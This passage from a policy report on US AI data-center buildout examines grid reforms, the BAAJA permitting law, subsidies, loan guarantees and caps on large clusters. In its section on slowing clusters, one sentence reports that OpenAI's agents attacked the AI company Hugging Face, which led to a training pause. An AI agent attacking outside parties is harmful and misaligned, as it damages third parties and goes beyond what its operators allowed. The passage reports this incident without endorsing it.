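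PJM also wants to buy new generating capacity. Its July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for 2028/2029, so it proposed a special purchase with contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. Covering the shortfall at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $200 million per gigawatt. That is 2% of the income a one-gigawatt cluster needs, so data centers could easily afford it. FERC nevertheless suspended the purchase until February 28, 2027, mainly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the bill, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. The new plants have until 2032/2033 to open.

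Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* summarizes an article in which the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that FERC's approach will work. They argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that data centers are too large and risky for rules designed around ordinary utility customers. They add that developers are already getting around the grid with off-grid power and projects such as the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The orders for on-site generators support their point about getting around the grid, but also make FERC's reforms harder to judge, because a developer who connects faster in 2028 might otherwise have bought generators and opened at about the same time.

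The proposed DATA Act of 2026 would make that detour easier. It would free privately financed, off-grid power systems from federal utility regulation but leave state and local siting rules as they are, according to Mondaq's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. The bill wouldn't have prevented the disputes over turbines in Southaven or the pipeline for Project Jupiter.

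### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

Congress has tried twice in a year to speed up federal permits. The SPEED Act, which would have shortened environmental reviews and limited lawsuits, passed the House in December 2025. Days later, the administration paused the leases of five offshore wind farms already under construction. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, the leading Democratic negotiators, then stopped talks on a permitting bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate*. Democrats saw little point in making permits easier to get if a president could suspend them at will.

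The bill that eventually passed addresses this objection. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the same two Democrats wrote with two Republicans, limits federal agencies' power to revoke permits they have issued. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026), and Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

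BAAJA relaxes federal barriers. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Senate text, lists deadlines of one or two years for environmental reviews and further deadlines for the permit decisions that follow. Opponents generally have 150 days to sue instead of six years. FERC gets more authority to approve interstate power lines, and some gas pipeline and grid improvements within existing corridors no longer need an environmental review.

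Courts also lose some of their power to stop a project. If an agency's environmental or historic-preservation review is faulty, a judge can normally only send it back for correction within 180 days, and the developer can keep building while the agency fixes it. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) notes that courts already rarely halted projects over environmental reviews alone, so losing the power to cancel the approval is the larger change. The firm expects opponents to turn to laws that BAAJA treats less strictly, such as the Endangered Species Act.

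How much this helps data centers depends on who was stopping them. Local governments had denied or banned 11 of the 16 projects that Relae counted as canceled in the third quarter of 2026, and federal deadlines would not have saved any of those 11. The Congressional Research Service says the role of federal permits varies by project. It also wrote in December 2025 that the industry had so far obtained enough electricity, which does not suggest that federal permits had been stopping data centers in general.

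BAAJA matters more for the largest sites, because they need new pipelines and power lines. For a pipeline like Project Jupiter's, the new law sets deadlines for the federal review and narrows the historic-preservation review, but it wouldn't change the position of New Mexico's State Land Office.

Wright made a much bigger claim for the law, telling reporters that "there's over a trillion dollars of projects that are approved," with funding lined up and only permitting in the way, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The figure covers energy and infrastructure in general, and he was promoting the bill at the time. If he is right, construction records should show a surge in starts within a year or two, even if interest rates and the supply of equipment don't change.

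The next table separates what each measure has changed on paper from when it could affect capacity.

| Measure | Limit it is meant to relax | Status in early December 2026 | Earliest likely effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | Land for data centers | Revoked in July 2025 | None |
| July 2025 order | Local zoning and federal review | Four Energy Department sites chosen | End of 2027 |
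| SPEED Act | Federal reviews and lawsuits | Passed the House, then stalled in the Senate | None |
| FERC's orders to grid operators | Slow grid connections | Six proposals awaiting decisions | 2027 |
| PJM's capacity purchase | Shortage of power plants | Suspended until February 28, 2027 | When the plants open, by 2032/2033 |
| BAAJA | Federal reviews, lawsuits, pipelines and power lines | Law since December 3 | About 2028 for projects already well advanced |

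A new project that applies in 2027 could wait up to two years for its review and take another one or two years to build, so the full effect of BAAJA won't be visible until around 2030. Developers started building a record amount of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, before any of the grid reforms or BAAJA took effect. The old federal rules therefore allowed a great deal of construction, though not necessarily as much as firms wanted.

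### The case for removing barriers

The most developed proposal is the Institute for Progress's "Special Compute Zones", areas where the federal government would help companies quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW each. Their combined capacity would eventually reach tens to hundreds of gigawatts. The zones could be on federal land where local control is limited, next to nuclear plants, or at soon-to-close coal plants that already have large grid connections.

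The institute argues that because chips are so expensive, a cluster has to run around the clock, which requires power that doesn't depend on the weather. But a power plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips last around four, and the cluster's owner may move to a cheaper site when replacing them. If the permit might also take years longer than planned, investors demand a very high return or stay away. The institute concludes that the government should remove the delays it causes and share some of the remaining risk.

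In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments. The institute thinks they spend too little on security now, because a firm that spends more than its rivals falls behind. Faster access to power would give companies a commercial reason to accept the cost.

Half of this argument is about private incentives, as one of the institute's own examples shows. NuScale was the first company to get American approval for a small nuclear reactor design, and its first project, in Utah, stopped for financial reasons, not for lack of that approval. Rising interest rates and material prices pushed the price of its power from $59 to $89 a megawatt-hour, and the utilities that had planned to buy it pulled out.

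Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) puts more weight on permits. It says that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, including 20 to 25 GW for training the leading models, and that a single training run would need a 5 GW data center. Building such a site could take two years, so developers would need their approvals by 2026, but many approvals take at least two years. Anthropic proposes that the government lease military and Energy Department land to developers so they can avoid state and local zoning. It also proposes one broad environmental review to cover many data centers, and federal partnerships to build power lines without lengthy state reviews. Under its proposals, the government could require utilities to connect a site when national security called for it.

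The 50 GW total now looks achievable, even though many of these approvals came too late or not at all. Goldman Sachs' forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to almost exactly 50 GW, although some of that is for ordinary cloud computing. But no site under construction in Epoch AI's records is due to reach even 2.5 GW, half the size of the 5 GW site, by mid-2028. That could be because permits and power lines limit giant sites more than the industry as a whole, or because developers don't want a 5 GW training run yet. The largest known run has used little more than 100 megawatts.

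Anthropic would benefit from its own advice, since it is short of computing power. Large technology companies also backed BAAJA, according to Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026). Their support suggests they expect the law to save them time or money, but a firm would want those savings even if permits were only its third or fourth most serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges other problems in its paper, including shortages of electricians and waits of about three years for American-made transformers and circuit breakers.

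### Household bills, pollution and consent

BAAJA requires data centers to pay for the new power plants and lines they need. Utilities must get financial assurances before they build anything for a new data center, and they must be able to recover the cost even if the customer leaves. Supporters also expect a larger electricity supply to lower prices, but the research firm Rhodium Group estimates that the law could cut household bills by at most $78 a year in 2040, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*.

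Critics don't believe that households will be protected. Elizabeth Bast of Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, called the bill a giveaway to fossil fuel companies and Big Tech at the expense of "people's energy bills", in a statement quoted by KSL's *Trump signs Sen. Mike Lee's permitting reform bill into law*. The cost rules don't fully address her concern. A data center that pays for its own substation still competes with everyone else for gas and generating capacity, which raises everyone's bills until new plants open.

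Disputes over pollution are different because the people who breathe it can usually fight it only at permit hearings and in court. A House committee postponed a vote scheduled for March 2026 on a bill that would have protected data center permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* says the group got more than 100 organizations to oppose the bill within 24 hours. BAAJA has since restricted many of the same lawsuits for all kinds of projects.

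Native American tribes have perhaps the strongest complaint about consent. Federal agencies previously had to consult them step by step about projects that might damage sacred sites. Under BAAJA, an agency would write a report and give the tribe 45 days to comment, says Wesley Furlong of the Native American Rights Fund in KUNC's *The Senate's permitting reform bill wants to speed up grid modernization* (2026). The environmental lawyer Chris Winter worries that a mistaken approval would be very hard to undo if courts can no longer halt a project over its review and later governments can no longer withdraw its permit. The limit on withdrawing permits, which reassured Democrats about wind farms, also protects oil wells and gas plants.

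Developers could try to pay residents for their consent instead of overriding their objections. Proposals range from paying full local property taxes, as Microsoft promised to do in January 2026, to sending every resident a yearly check. One percent of the yearly income that a one-gigawatt cluster needs is about $104 million, or $5,200 per person in a county of 20,000. Even a much smaller offer would test whether residents object to data centers as such or to getting nothing from them. Some communities would refuse any offer. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, turned down a deal, and a tribe is unlikely to sell a burial ground.

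### Loan guarantees and the backstop dispute

Public money acts on the other side of the decision, by raising the return or reducing the risk. Take the trillion-dollar cluster that needs $274 billion of income a year if success is certain:

- A 35% tax credit, the rate that American chip factories get, would cut the up-front cost to $650 billion and the income needed to about $187 billion a year. It would cost the government $350 billion.
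- A federal loan guarantee might cut the interest rate from 8.5% to 5.75%, the gap between the riskier and safer parts of Anthropic's chip loan. On $1 trillion repaid over five years, that would save about $18 billion a year. If there were a 12% chance of default and lenders recovered half their money, the guarantee would cost taxpayers up to $60 billion on average.
- The government could also be a customer. If the cluster had only an even chance of commercial success, it would need $525 billion a year in the good case. If the government paid $100 billion a year for computing whatever happened, the owner would need only about $325 billion from everyone else, ignoring the cost of keeping an unsuccessful cluster running.

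The guarantee looks weak here because the comparison includes only the interest saved. Its main use would be to persuade lenders who would otherwise refuse to lend.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised this possibility at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 5, 2025. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses. Within hours, Friar wrote that the company was not seeking a government backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word.

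David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. He also thought governments might reasonably build and own AI infrastructure for themselves.

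The denial was narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter dated October 27 to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. A tax credit doesn't expose taxpayers to a default, but on $1 trillion of spending it would cost them far more than the guarantee is likely to.

Broadcom and Google took on some of the role Friar had described by backing most of the debt for Anthropic's clusters, so clusters costing tens of billions of dollars did not need a federal guarantee. A trillion-dollar cluster might be too large for any supplier to guarantee, which would again raise the question of whether a federal guarantee is needed. A government that guaranteed the debt would face the same problem as Broadcom, because it would probably have to pay during an AI slump, when its tax revenue was falling too.

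### When a subsidy only raises prices

A subsidy adds capacity only if someone can supply more. Economists measure this with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *a*, is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand, *b*, is the percentage by which purchases fall. A small subsidy to buyers, worth a share *s* of the price, increases the quantity sold by about

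s × a × b / (a + b)

and increases the price that sellers receive by about s × b / (a + b).

Suppose the government pays 10% of the price of AI chips, and *b* is 1. Over the next two years the number of factories is nearly fixed, so *a* might be only 0.1. The subsidy would then raise the number of chips by 0.9% and the price by 9.1%, so nearly all the money would go to chip and memory makers. With enough time to build new factories, *a* might be 2, and the same subsidy would raise the number of chips by 6.7% and the price by 3.3%. The elasticities are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, given how long chip factories take to build.

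Subsidizing suppliers of scarce equipment works better. Turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they remember how orders collapsed after 2001. A government that promised to buy unsold turbines would take on the risk that holds them back. Anthropic proposed something similar, with loans and loan guarantees for American producers of turbines and grid components, and strategic reserves of both. The Institute for Progress wants to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct and finance industrial production. Using the law to pay for another blade factory would add turbines, while using it to move data centers to the front of the turbine queue would only push other buyers back.

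Even where supply can grow, a subsidy may pay for things that firms would buy anyway. A 35% credit on all of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers are investing this year would cost about $255 billion, mostly for projects already under way. A government could limit this by supporting only capacity that has no private funding, but developers would then have a reason to hide their funding.

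The argument about scarce chips has one exception. A government that wants a single giant cluster, rather than more computing in total, can get it by helping one buyer outbid the rest. The chips would come from other firms' data centers, so a trillion-dollar subsidy could produce a trillion-dollar cluster while adding very little to the country's computing power.

### Slowing or capping the largest clusters

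Some people don't want more to be built, because they want time to test increasingly capable models before developers train still larger ones, or because they fear what one company could do with so much computing power. Others care mainly about bills, water and noise. Very large clusters are attractive to regulate because they are few, take years to build and are visible in satellite images. The main objections to a cap are that it would delay useful work as well as dangerous work, and that rivals abroad might not accept one.

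In 2026, AI developers began to call for slower progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers.

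Slowing model training and limiting construction are different policies. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September it paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Construction continued, and October's construction starts were close to a record. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, so a pause in training removes little of the reason to build. If the pause lasts a year, the developer will have many more chips to train with when it ends.

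A national moratorium would act directly on construction, but slowly. At the third quarter's pace, a one-year ban on new starts would hold back about 34 GW of capacity. The 58 GW already under construction would still open if the ban exempted it, so the shortfall would appear mainly in 2028 and 2029. TSMC and the memory makers would keep producing, and some of the chips would go to data centers abroad. Even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, the ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

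If expected profit limits cluster size, a cap set above the size that firms want has almost no immediate effect. Suppose Congress banned any site with more than 5 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 1.25 GW, and the record has doubled every ten months, so on that trend no site would reach the limit until the summer of 2028, or until the spring of 2030 on the slower trend in Epoch AI's projections. That delay could be a reason to pass the ban early, while few companies have anything to lose. But the ban could also discourage investment before then, if investors would have paid for a first stage only because a larger one might follow.

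A cap in gigawatts would also weaken over time. Computing power per watt is rising by 40% a year, so a 5 GW site built two years from now could do nearly twice as much computing as one built today. Developers could also get around the cap by linking several smaller sites. A limit on the computing power used in one training run would avoid both problems, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which they can't learn from satellite images.

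If government permission is the limit, local refusals and state moratoriums already slow construction, though nobody planned them as a limit on AI. They stop sites because of location and neighbors' anger, regardless of what the chips would be used for. A rich developer can buy generators or move to another county, while a smaller one gives up, so these barriers may even increase the largest firms' share of computing power. BAAJA also loosens some of them for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, which matters to anyone relying on them to slow AI.

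Where chips are the limit, governments have much more influence over clusters, because so few companies make advanced chips. A quota on these chips or on the machines that print them would affect every cluster, including linked sites and those with their own power plants. Export controls already hold China back in this way. To impose a worldwide cap, the United States would need cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies would lose sales.

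### Which measure fits which diagnosis

| If the main limit is | To speed up building | To slow it down | Likely to waste money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government barriers | Deadlines for approvals, flexible grid connections, payments to host communities | National approval for the largest clusters, or longer moratoriums | Subsidies for projects that still can't get permission |
| Private incentives | Tax credits, loan guarantees or long government contracts for computing | A tax on very large clusters, or a refusal to guarantee their debts; a cap has little effect until returns rise | Federal land and faster permits for projects that nobody will fund |
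| Chips and memory | Purchase guarantees for new factories, several years ahead | Quotas on advanced chips or the machines that make them | Subsidies for chip buyers, which mostly raise prices in the short run |
| Turbines, transformers and skilled workers | Support for new factories, guaranteed orders and training | Limits on on-site generation, or priority for other electricity users | Subsidies for buyers of the same equipment, or faster permits for power plants that have no turbines |
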